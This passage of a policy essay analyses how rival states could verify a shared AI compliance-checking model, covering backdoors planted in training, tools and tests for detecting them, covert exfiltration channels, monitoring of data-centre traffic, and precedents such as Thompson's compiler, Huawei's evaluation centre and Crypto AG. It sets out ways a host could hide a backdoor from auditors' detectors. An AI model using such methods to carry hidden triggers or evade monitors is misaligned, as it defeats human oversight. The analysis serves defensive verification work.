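1. The host privately preloads several sets of detectors with a negative of the warhead's neutron image. Each detector starts with the number of counts that a genuine warhead would block.
2. The inspector randomly assigns one set to a reference warhead that it believes is genuine, and the other sets to the warheads under inspection.
3. A neutron beam passes through each warhead into its detectors while both sides measure the strength of the beam.
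4. The inspector reads the detectors. If a warhead matches the reference, every detector shows a total that the two sides agreed in advance, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

Neutron counts vary by chance, and this variation could reveal information. The host's preloads vary in the same way, so the totals have the same spread that an empty beam would produce. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, with no electronics that anyone could tamper with.

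In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on steel and aluminium cubes under a metal hood. An arrangement identical to the reference produced only random variation around the expected count of about 1,200 bubbles. Three of the four altered arrangements were clearly distinguishable from the reference. The fourth, with aluminium in place of one steel cube, gave a result that chance alone would produce 1.3% of the time, so inspectors would probably want to repeat the test.

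Philippe and colleagues also worked out the odds for a host that presents nine fakes beside one genuine reference. Its best plan is to prepare nine detector sets that match the fakes and one that matches the reference. The random assignment puts the genuine set on the reference one time in ten, and then the host escapes. If a test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the total chance of escape is

1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10 = 19%.

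Further rounds lower it.

An inspector in B's position would need to count bubbles, test spare detectors at home and make a choice the host can't predict, but wouldn't need to know how to design a warhead or hide a fault in a circuit. It would also need one warhead it knew to be genuine, which it could get by picking one from a deployed missile.

### Copies of one model

Random choice gives B no such protection against a backdoor in a model's weights. Suppose A makes ten copies of the verifier, and B picks one at random to use and takes the other nine home to examine. B could detect changes to only some of the copies by comparing the files. But if A planted the backdoor during training, all ten copies would contain it, and B would learn no more from examining nine than from examining one.

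The workshop paper in INMM's proceedings describes a similar limit for circuits. An inspector who picks one circuit out of ten and takes the others apart can deal with a host that swaps circuits during assembly or shipping. Flaws from the manufacturing stage, which for a model is training, remain the hardest to detect.

B could ask A to train ten different models and choose among them. This would help if A had planted backdoors in only a few of them and B could recognize a backdoor. If A hid backdoors in all ten using the same method, and B's auditors didn't know that method, they would probably miss every one.

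B also has no equivalent of the reference warhead. A state is unlikely to put fake warheads on its own missiles, because it would lose part of its deterrent. But A could use a backdoored model for its own work at little risk, as long as nobody else learned the trigger. A's reliance on a model is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### A limit on what the verifier can reveal

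The number of different verdict sequences a verifier can produce limits how much it can leak through its verdicts. With *k* yes-or-no verdicts there are 2^*k* sequences, which carry at most *k* bits, whatever the model computes. With *m* permitted answers, the limit is *k* × log₂ *m* bits. *Agentic Witnessing* permits four answers (true, false, unsure and error), or two bits per question, so the answers in a typical session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits.

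A limit of 80 bits per session would prevent a 256-bit key from leaking in any one session, but four sessions could leak 320 bits. A and B would need a limit that covers the whole life of the agreement.

If the verifier rarely has reason to flag an honest host, B can set a much tighter limit on how much information the verdicts carry. Suppose the verifier makes 1,000 checks on B's records, and B halts the arrangement as soon as more than five come back "not compliant". Unless B halts the arrangement, only about 8.3 × 10^12 sequences of verdicts are possible, so the verdicts can carry at most about 43 bits instead of 1,000.

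B can enforce all this with an output filter and a counter, without understanding the model. It also has to block the other ways information could leave the machine. *Agentic Witnessing* suggests giving every answer after the same delay, such as 20 minutes, so that timing carries no information. B also has to limit the number of breakdowns because, as Cankaya points out, a deliberate failure can send one bit.

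In *Agentic Witnessing*, the inspector writes the questions, so a hostile inspector could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1. A and B could prevent this by writing the questions into their agreement.

Like any information barrier, though, a bit limit does nothing to stop a false "compliant" or "not compliant".

### Two verifiers

B could depend less on A's model if each state supplied its own. Both models would read the same records in the sealed room, and the states would agree on a rule for combining the two verdicts. Suppose A is the host, and a sound model catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest records. The table shows what happens under three rules when one side rigs its model.

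| Rule | A's violations, if A's model always clears A | A's honest records, if B's model always accuses A |
|---|---|---|
| Both models must report a violation | 0% caught | 1% flagged |
| Either model can report a violation | 95% caught | 100% flagged |
| Human inspectors examine split verdicts | 95% go to inspectors | 99% go to inspectors |

The first rule lets A block all detection by rigging its own model. The second lets B accuse A whenever it likes.

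Under the third rule, neither side can decide the outcome by rigging its model. If A's model clears everything, B's sound model still flags 95% of the violations for inspection. If B's model falsely flags A, the inspectors find nothing, and after a few such cases A has good evidence that B's model is faulty or rigged. Every inspection also gives both states a more reliable answer to check the two models against.

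This procedure exposes A's secrets to human inspectors. A hostile B could rig its model just to get inspectors into A's records. A quota on inspections would discourage false accusations by B, because each one would use up an inspection. But A would know when B had run out of inspections, and could then cheat more safely. The Soviet Union and the United States faced a similar choice when they argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year.

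Honest mistakes also cause splits. If the two sound models each wrongly flag 1% of honest records, and err independently, they disagree on 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of those records. That leads to about six inspections per 300 checks, or nearly 20,000 a day at a million checks a day. Limiting needless inspections to one a year at 300 checks a day would require each model to wrongly flag no more than about one honest record in 219,000.

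Cankaya also has the states investigate when the computers in his design disagree. He leaves open how they should investigate, which he regards as partly a political question.

Under the third rule, B has to be able to train a model that recognizes violations, but the model doesn't have to be as good as A's. If 1% of records show a violation, a model that catches 95% of violations needs about 314 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A model that catches only 60% needs about 498. B can therefore make up for a weaker model with more checks if the model misses violations at random. If A learns of a disguise that B's model always misses, more checks won't find the violations A hides that way.

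A could learn this by experimenting on a copy of B's weights, and it will probably ask for one so that it can look for leaks. B can cite the bit limit as a reason to refuse, since a model that can output only one word can't reveal much, however B built it. But the model would run in A's building, so B would have to protect the machine against theft.

The two models may also share weaknesses. If both learned from much the same public text, one misleading passage in A's records might lead both to wrongly report "compliant", leaving no disagreement for anyone to inspect.

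### Proofs that a weaker party can check

B could also ask A to prove what its computers did. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover answers unpredictable questions from a much weaker checker. The checker nearly always accepts an honest prover's answers and rejects a dishonest prover's.

For example, suppose A claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, *X* and *Y*, gives a third table, *Z*. If each has 10,000 rows, repeating the work by the ordinary method takes 10^12 multiplications. B can instead pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and check whether

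*X*(*Yr*) = *Zr*,

which takes about 3 × 10^8. If *Z* is wrong anywhere, this check fails at least half the time. Twenty checks leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error, for under 1% of the original work.

Large AI models consist mostly of such multiplications, and cryptographers can turn proofs about them into zero-knowledge proofs. A could then prove that the agreed model returned "compliant" on a set of records without letting any of B's equipment near them. Cankaya treats this as a second option until it takes less computing power. He cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, 3,000 proofs a day would take 28 such chips. A state could easily afford that, but a real verifier would probably be a larger model and would have to read far more text.

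B would need only a program to check the proofs, which it could write itself. However, the proofs would show only that the agreed weights ran, which would not rule out a clearing backdoor.

### Secret data and outside judgement

Some claims depend on a judgement that nobody can write down as a program, such as an expert's opinion or the result of a laboratory test. In October 2026 Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, examined whether a prover can show that such a claim is correct while keeping the underlying data secret. They call the outside source an oracle, *f*, and write the claim as

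there is a *w* such that *D*^*f*(*x*, *w*) = 1.

Here *w* is the secret data, *x* is the public conclusion, and *D* is an agreed procedure that consults the oracle and returns 1 if the conclusion holds. They proved that no method can do this for every such procedure, even if the checker is allowed much more time than the procedure takes.

The proof by Chiesa and colleagues uses an imaginary table with 2^*m* rows and *m* columns, which the oracle fills with random zeros and ones. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros, and the label of that row is the prover's secret. A dishonest prover can pick any row, pretend that it is all zeros, and otherwise send the same messages as an honest one. The checker can discover the lie only by looking up that row, which requires the label, so a checker that is hard to fool must learn the secret. Chiesa and colleagues compare this to a company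 that wants to test a secret drug molecule before paying for it, but needs the molecule to run the test.

The result extends to debate between two AI systems. If both debaters have the secret data, either can pass it to the judge. If only one has it, the other debater and the judge can pool what they learn, which puts them in the same position as the single checker. Debate looked promising for a weaker judge in the games Engels and colleagues ran, but it has no general way to keep A's records secret.

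A proof may still be possible in particular cases, because the theorem's hard example has random answers and a real judgement may have some structure that a proof can use. The theorem also doesn't prevent A from proving what an agreed model computed, because the weights are fixed and both states can write out the whole computation. It applies when the verdict depends on people, or on a model whose owner will only answer questions about it.

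Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around their own theorem. If the oracle digitally signs each answer, the prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds validly signed answers that lead to the claimed result. This works for every such procedure, under a standard cryptographic assumption, and requires little work from the checker. But the signer sees the questions, which may contain the secrets, and both sides have to trust it to sign only genuine answers. A and B would therefore need a trusted third party, and they wanted a shared verifier because they had no such party.

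### Joint randomness and retraining

Some of the backdoors that no auditor can detect require the planter to choose the random numbers for training. A and B could choose those numbers together. Each state picks a number and sends the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so the result is random if either state chose at random. B needs only a source of randomness that it trusts and a standard fingerprinting program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses such joint coin flips for network traffic, and the same method should work for training. A would have to commit to its code and data first, since otherwise it could adapt them to the numbers. A state that refused to reveal its number would have to forfeit, since otherwise it could keep restarting until it liked the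 result. B would also have to confirm that the training used the agreed numbers, for instance by repeating randomly chosen stages. Even then, A could plant a backdoor through the training data.

B could also insist on changing the finished model, for example by training it further on B's own data, to try to destroy any backdoor. This takes less skill than finding a backdoor, but B would have trouble telling whether it had worked, because an audit that missed the backdoor before could also miss what was left of it. Theorems on backdoor removal give B little assurance, since a planter can make a network that resists further training, and removal is guaranteed only for tasks with a simple, known structure. A would also have reason to fear that B had used the extra training to plant a backdoor of its own. The two states could do the extra training together, on data that both had examined and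 with jointly chosen random numbers. They would then have to retest the model's accuracy, because retraining can reduce it.

### Monitoring without mutually trusted chips

Some recent designs for monitoring data centres have no complex digital part that both states must trust. Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He proposes instead that each state use its own processors, connected through optical parts that anyone can inspect.

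The most important part is a splitter, which copies the light in an optical fibre. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, with no circuit to tamper with. In the device that Cankaya and colleagues describe, the inspector's processor fingerprints the data centre's traffic and sends the fingerprints out, and a splitter gives the host an identical copy of the outgoing signal. The host computes the fingerprints from its own data and compares them with the copy to check that nothing else has left.

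The host might also try to smuggle out the results of a secret training run by hiding data in network packet fields that the sender can fill freely, such as port numbers. The device overwrites these fields with numbers that the two states choose by joint coin flip. Fixed numbers would be simpler to check, but outsiders could predict them and hijack connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

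B doesn't have to close every hidden channel. Cankaya thinks holding them below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, A would need about 250 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes another way to limit smuggling. The inspector picks an output at random, and the host has to show that a permitted computation predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the output can carry.

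Random choice works well in these designs, because anyone can see when a record doesn't match its fingerprint. A has to commit to its records before B chooses which ones to check. If A has misreported 0.1% of them, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is.

B may not have enough fast chips to repeat A's computations. Cankaya's proposal would let B use fast machines it doesn't trust, controlled by a small device it does trust. The device passes on the inputs but withholds A's claimed result, so a tampered machine can't copy it. However, if A made the fast machine, A could have built it to give a prearranged false result on certain inputs. B would therefore be wise to repeat some of the work on its own slower chips.

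Baker and colleagues note that network taps are easier to install on servers than on individual chips but may reveal less there. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that the paper's approach fails if the host can build data centres that the inspector doesn't know about. A respondent accepts this but sets the problem aside as more political than technical.

These designs can show that A ran fifty jobs exactly as it declared them, but not whether the jobs were pieces of one forbidden training run, a question Cankaya and colleagues leave out. Allowing only models on an approved list would need less judgement, but somebody would still have to decide which models belong on it. A limit on total computation is also fairly mechanical to apply, but Cankaya expects such totals to reveal too little to prevent secret development.

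The fingerprints let B postpone part of the judgement. The host has to keep its records for as long as the agreement requires, so the states can re-examine them with newer software, and a host that wants to cheat has to guess what that software will miss. If A used a trigger this year to get past the shared verifier, the states could later use a model without the same backdoor to find the violation in the same records. B would only have to store the fingerprints and insist on the second examination, though by then A might already have what it wanted.

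## Can shared auditing tools close the gap?

Shared tools can save B's auditors a lot of work, but B can't rely on a clean result from a tool that A made. If the tool finds a backdoor, B can confirm it by running the triggering input and observing what the model does. B can't confirm a clean result this way, and A may know what the tool misses.

### What the states could share

**Evaluation software** runs tests on a model and records its answers. Inspect, from Britain's AISI, is free to download, and Singapore's Project Moonshot is a similar tool. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined, used both in a trial testing exercise, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the auditor's work. A researcher describes a situation, one AI model acts it out with the model under audit, and another reads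 the conversation and scores it for deception and other warning signs. Petri suits behaviour that shows up in many conversations, but its conversations would almost never include, by chance, a trigger that only A knows.

**Test sets** of models with known backdoors let auditors practise finding backdoors and compare detectors. NIST has published many of the TrojAI models, though most are small and old.

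**Interpretability tools** include NNsight, a free library for examining a model's internal activity, and sparse autoencoders that researchers have trained for particular models.

Providing computing power and training for each other's auditors would be new for governments. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared international research cluster, but if A ran the machines, it could watch how B audits. Universities already exchange some expertise. Since 2017, Americans writing AI safety papers have had co-authors from China more often than from any other foreign country, though most of these papers have no foreign author.

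Chinese researchers can download all this software. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has published its own sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an American open model. There seems to be no public record of whether Chinese government testers use Inspect or Petri. Since so much is already public, A would help B most by sharing what it keeps to itself, such as internal tools, records of failed audits and the time of experienced people.

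### What the supplier knows about a tool's failures

The builders of a detector usually know best what it misses. A's engineers will have tested theirs on many backdoored models and noted which backdoors it missed. They could give B the same detector, report its score accurately, and then use a kind of backdoor it misses.

Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A has planted a backdoor. A's tool catches 90% of backdoors on A's benchmark, and B's own methods catch 30%. If the two fail independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%, and an audit that finds nothing lowers B's suspicion to about 3%. But if A would pick a backdoor that its own tool misses, only B's methods count, and B's suspicion should fall only to about 23%.

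Publishing a tool doesn't solve this, since A can still test its backdoors against the tool. B would do better to modify a public tool in secret, so that A can't test backdoors against the version B uses. B could run Petri with its own scenarios and models, or train a detector on its own examples.

A could also hand over its records of failures, but B could not tell whether they were complete.

### Thompson's compiler

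A tool may also do something different from what its published code specifies. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how to use a compiler to do this. A compiler is the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run.

Ken Thompson first altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he made a second alteration, which inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete both from the source code. Every later copy of the compiler would still contain them, with no trace in any source code.

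Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code makes untrusted code safe. He added that he could have hidden his backdoor in any program that handles other programs, or even in a chip's microcode. B could read every line of a shared auditing tool, compile it with A's compiler, and still get a program that ignores one kind of backdoor.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) describes a remedy that uses a second compiler from an unrelated maker. Suppose B doubts a compiler, *C*, that its maker built by compiling *C*'s source code with *C* itself. B also has an unrelated compiler, *T*.

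1. B uses *T* to compile *C*'s source code, which produces a new compiler, *C*₁.
2. B uses *C*₁ to compile the same source code again, which produces *C*₂.
3. B compares *C*₂ with *C*, bit by bit.

*C*₁ will look different from *C* because *T* generates instructions differently. But if *C* has not been tampered with, it follows the same source code as *C*₁. The two should then produce the same output from the same input, so *C*₂ should be identical to *C*. If *C* contains Thompson's alterations, *C*₂ will lack them and will differ from *C*. In 2009 Wheeler concluded in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that an identical result shows that the compiler matches its source code, provided, among other assumptions, that *T* does not contain the same trick and that compiling the same code twice gives the same result.

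Evron (2009), replying to Wheeler on a mailing list, noted that the problem extends beyond compilers, up and down the chain, until people accept something on blind faith. Wheeler answered that "compiler" can reasonably cover other components. With this method, B relies on two unrelated makers not having planted the same thing, instead of trusting A's compiler.

### An equivalent for AI auditors

B can use Wheeler's method directly on a compiler for ordinary auditing software, but not on the AI models that drive a tool like Petri. The rules of a programming language determine what a program does, so two untampered compilers must translate it into programs that behave the same way. But no such rules determine what an auditor should conclude about a suspicious model, so two untampered AI auditors will often reach different conclusions.

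One partial equivalent of Wheeler's test is to repeat the training. The training code, data and random numbers take the place of the source code, and the weights take the place of the compiled program. But different chips round numbers differently, so B might have to accept small differences, and A could hide a change among them. Repeating everything takes as much computing as the original training. Spot checks take less but are weak against a single change. If A divided the training into 1,000 stages and tampered with one, B would have only a 10% chance of catching it by repeating 100 at random. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out a backdoor in the training data, just as Wheeler's test can't rule out one in the source code.

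Another option is to have auditing models from unrelated developers examine the same verifier, and to investigate anything that any of them finds. The auditors don't have to agree, because B can test each suspicious input itself. A rigged auditor could leave A's backdoor out of its own report but couldn't remove it from the others'. This works only if the auditors are independent. If Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones, as the House committee claims, a Chinese auditor may have picked up some of the same blind spots.

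### What a rival might gain

A also has reason to worry about sharing its auditing tools, because they could help B hide backdoors of its own. If A explains what its detectors look for, B learns what to avoid. B could also test a backdoor against A's detectors before planting it.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues write that early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Sharing a backdoor detector is different because it also helps people who plant backdoors, while having a permissive action link doesn't help a state break into another state's warheads.

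For any joint work on AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues ask whether it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm.

They consider verification mechanisms suitable mainly because these check claims a state has already made. A method for confirming how much computation a training run used is unlikely to make anyone's models more capable. States can also limit the checks to information both sides already have, much as Open Skies members limited their cameras. Both sides are more likely to trust and use a mechanism they developed together.

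They approve with reservations, because building checks into chips could require each side to reveal how its chips work, and inspectors could learn about a data centre's security. A rival could also plant what they call a "verification backdoor", which would let it pretend to comply. They suggest developing the mechanism in the open and paying large rewards to people who find faults. But a state that planned to use a fault could keep quiet about it, as it could in an open cipher competition.

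It isn't clear that Bucknall and colleagues' favourable view of cooperation on verification extends to tools for finding backdoors. They distinguish verification from discovering new facts about a system, which is what a search for backdoors tries to do. They place software like Inspect under infrastructure and model testing under evaluations, and rate both as harder areas for cooperation than verification. Infrastructure has many uses and is open to tampering. Some evaluation methods draw the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival could use them to improve its own. However, they think general frameworks like Inspect and Moonshot probably don't expose sensitive information, so A could share those at little risk, though sharing its best detectors is a harder case.

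### The Huawei centre

Britain's audits of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei show how much an auditor can learn with the supplier's help and what it may still be unable to establish. BT, the country's main telecoms company, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. British intelligence warned that China might exploit weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. In November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened under an agreement between Huawei and the government.

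Huawei paid for the whole centre and employed its staff, all of them British nationals, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The staff needed security clearance, and their director had been a deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The parliamentary committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. When it learned otherwise, it called the arrangement "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff.

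The government decided to leave them at Huawei. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) argued that this was the best way to keep full access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for outsiders. Instead, GCHQ took the lead in senior appointments, and in 2014 the government set up an oversight board with a GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy.

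To assess a product, the centre needed the code for both the product and the platform it ran on. Huawei began releasing the platform code only in March 2012, seven years after the BT contract. GCHQ had warned that nobody could go through more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything.

### Matching the code to the product

The staff also had to confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks, which meant compiling it themselves and getting a program equivalent to the one Huawei had delivered. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* explains why this was hard. Huawei compiled its software on machines that still held leftovers from earlier work. Some of its compilers were out of date, and some could give different results from the same code. The centre could not easily recreate many of these conditions.

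Huawei provided four products for a trial. The centre reproduced one of them, but British operators couldn't use that version because it depended on things their networks lacked. Checks on the other three were unfinished or had not begun by the end of 2018.

The code was also harder to read than it should have been. Huawei required programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory, but some code in the software for a mobile base station gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad habits instead of fixing them.

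The board said in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* that the centre's work gave assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". By 2019 it could offer only limited assurance. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in a year, some old faults had survived into new versions, and Huawei had not produced a credible plan to fix the underlying problems. Even that assurance depended on how well the centre understood the equipment already in use, and the board did not assume that this knowledge would carry over to new products.

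The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advised the board, did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. But any attacker who found them might have been able to exploit them.

The board described the centre's researchers as world-class, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the limited assurance. A weaker auditor might have found fewer faults and felt more confident.

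Matching improved in 2020, when, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, Huawei supplied eight product builds that the centre could link to their source code. Huawei also promised to do the same for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from that December. Yet the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software that year. American sanctions had also disrupted the centre's work. The National Cyber Security Centre advised operators to stop buying some products because it feared that tighter American rules would keep it from providing enough assurance about them.

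B can easily check that the sealed computer holds the weights it examined. It is harder to check that the training process produced those weights, so B should ask for reproducible training before the work starts. British officials first demanded proper control of Huawei's software versions in 2010 and were still asking for it in 2019.

B should also insist on choosing what to examine. In 2020 a contractual matter limited which products the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) could in practice send for analysis, and the board objected that the NCSC had to be free to choose.

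### What B can check or rebuild

Each shared tool leaves B with some checks it can do alone and some doubt it can't remove.

| Shared tool | What B can do itself | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software | Read the code, compile it with its own compiler and run it offline | What the standard tests leave out |
| AI models inside a tool | Replace them with its own | Whether its models have the same blind spots |
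| Sparse autoencoders | Train new ones on the verifier | Whether they reveal a hidden trigger |
| Backdoored test models | Run each trigger to confirm that it works | Which hiding methods A left out |
| Computing power | Repeat some of the work on its own machines | What A learns from the work B runs on A's machines |

B gains most from tools it can take apart and alter. A sealed service that returns only a score for each model would give B little reason to trust it, even if the service did very well on benchmarks.

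B can test its own auditors by having one team train practice verifiers, some with backdoors, and another team audit them without knowing which are which. Suppose B needs a detection probability of 0.77, as in the earlier example with a 30% suspicion and a tenfold loss. If the auditors find all 12 planted backdoors and raise few false alarms, they are probably good enough against backdoors of that kind, because a team with a detection probability of 0.77 would find all 12 only about 4% of the time.

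The result may not hold for methods that B's planters don't know. But it is more useful than A's benchmark score, because it tests both B's people and the software on backdoors that A didn't choose. B's planters can also run A's tool on their own backdoors and keep the ones it misses. Each missed backdoor shows B a blind spot that A may already know about, and gives B's auditors an example to work on.

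## Can third parties audit on the weaker side's behalf?

Third parties can add to B's own audit, but none that exists today could replace it. B needs an auditor skilled enough to find what A could hide, and independent enough from A that B can believe a clean result. Independence matters less when the auditor finds a backdoor, because B can confirm the finding itself.

Strength on one requirement can't make up for weakness on the other. Let *s* be the chance that an honest auditor would find a backdoor, and *q* the chance that A, if it planted one, also controls the auditor. The detection probability B can count on is then

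*d* = (1 − *q*)*s*.

If B sees a 30% chance that A has planted a backdoor, and would lose ten times as much from a compromised verifier as it would gain from an honest one, it needs *d*, the chance that an audit catches a backdoor, to be at least 0.77. Even an auditor that never missed a backdoor when working independently would fall short if B saw a 30% chance that A controlled it, because *d* would be only 0.70.

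A third party's biggest advantage may be access to A's training data and methods, which A might refuse to show B for fear that B would copy them. Baker and colleagues think a host may more easily trust a third party not to steal information or tamper with equipment. This access could help a lot, since every team that found the hidden goal in Anthropic's auditing experiment had the training data. But A would have to trust the auditor not to pass on what it sees, which rules out anyone too close to B.

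### Allies, neutral states and private evaluators

Most people who have built a frontier model work for American or Chinese developers, so few outsiders have the skill to audit one. If China is the weaker side, Britain's AISI probably has the most experienced government testers outside the two rivals. But Britain has close ties to the United States, so China would have to wonder whether AISI would report a backdoor that American intelligence had planted. China has no ally with comparable experience.

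Neutral states are easier to believe but know less about advanced AI. A neutral country can have people who have trained a large language model from start to finish, as Swiss public universities showed in 2025 when they released Apertus with its training data and code. However, Apertus was well behind the frontier, and its developers trained it on Nvidia chips. US chip rules also apply abroad. In November the US Commerce Department further restricted access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An audit may not need many chips, but a government that wants to keep buying them has a reason to avoid findings that embarrass the United States.

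Europe has a similar problem. John Gong, an economist in Beijing, considers Europe an important player in AI governance but says it lacks the capital, talent and energy to develop the most advanced systems, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Private evaluators such as METR in California and Apollo Research in London test models for the companies that make them. They have relevant skills, but they need those companies' cooperation. The American government could also restrict what an American evaluator tells a rival state. China would probably see these evaluators much as it sees AISI.

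So if B is China, the auditors it could trust most would often be less skilled than its own. But if B has no frontier AI developer, almost any experienced auditor would know more than its own experts. B could even ask A's main rival. If the United States supplied the verifier, for example, Chinese experts would have the skill to look for a backdoor and a strong motive to find one. They might also falsely claim to have found one, or keep quiet about one they hoped to use. B could expose a false claim by asking for an input that triggers the backdoor, but it would have no way to tell if they were hiding a real one.

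Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. B could likewise bring foreign experts into its own audit team. B would keep control of the work but would still have to judge whether each expert was working for A.

### Crypto AG

Governments have misjudged a supplier's independence before. During the Cold War, many of them bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. More than 100 governments used the company's equipment over the years.

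The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The public did not learn who had owned the company until 2020, when the Washington Post and German and Swiss broadcasters reported on the agencies' internal histories.

Suspicious customers had trouble getting honest advice. In 1982, after the Falklands War, Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its messages. According to the Washington Post, the company sent its mathematical adviser, a Swedish professor who was secretly working with the CIA. He blamed an outdated voice scrambler and said the main machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership since 1993.

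Crypto AG sold equipment rather than audits, but B could make the same mistake with an auditor. B could check where an auditor was registered, who owned it on paper and whether its experts came from neutral countries, but Crypto AG would have passed all of those checks. The Soviet Union and China never became customers. They had their own codebreakers and cipher designers, so unlike a state with few experts, they didn't need to rely on a company's neutrality.

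### The test-ban data centre

Nuclear test monitoring offers a better precedent. A state without its own seismic network can't easily tell a distant underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 therefore created a worldwide monitoring system and an International Data Centre in Vienna. The treaty has never come into force, but the centre already operates. It sends states the raw measurements and a list of detected events with estimated times and locations. It also offers software and training so that states can analyse the data themselves. In 2006 the system detected North Korea's first nuclear test, an explosion of less than a kiloton.

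The treaty leaves member states, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, so a state that doubts the centre's analysis can go back to the measurements or ask another country's seismologists.

Scientists had prepared for this long before governments agreed on a treaty. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from Western, communist and neutral countries. The group ran three large international trials, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the second, experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed data from stations around the world. By the time governments were finishing the treaty, a prototype of the Vienna centre was running near Washington, and its software later went to Vienna.

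Other states could accept relying on American software partly because they could compare the results with their own records. Earthquakes also test the system constantly, and everyone would notice if the centre often missed ones that national networks had recorded. Auditors of AI models have no such steady supply of test cases, because nobody knows how many real backdoors they have missed.

An international secretariat for AI could still divide the work in the same way. It could run the audit and give both states every test input, every answer and the code it used, leaving each state to judge the results. B could then repeat any test and have someone else look for gaps. But the secretariat could not hand over everything if A had shown it the training data on condition that B never saw that data.

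### Building an AI secretariat

A new secretariat would take a long time to become useful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed on its inspection model only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. It also says an AI agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency would do little for B if B were China.

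Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools the IAEA uses. She rates a database of public information about AI development as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without any government's consent. She gives a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre a low feasibility rating because it requires a central body with the power to demand that information. Public information could help a weaker state notice a suspicious data centre, but it wouldn't help find a backdoor in a model.

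Staffing would also be hard. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fifty engineers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which a group of rich states could afford. But high pay would not make the inspectors independent, because most suitable people would come from American and Chinese companies, and many would hold shares in them or hope to return.

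The United States might also refuse to join. In November President Trump said that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI.)

### Who inspected in past treaties

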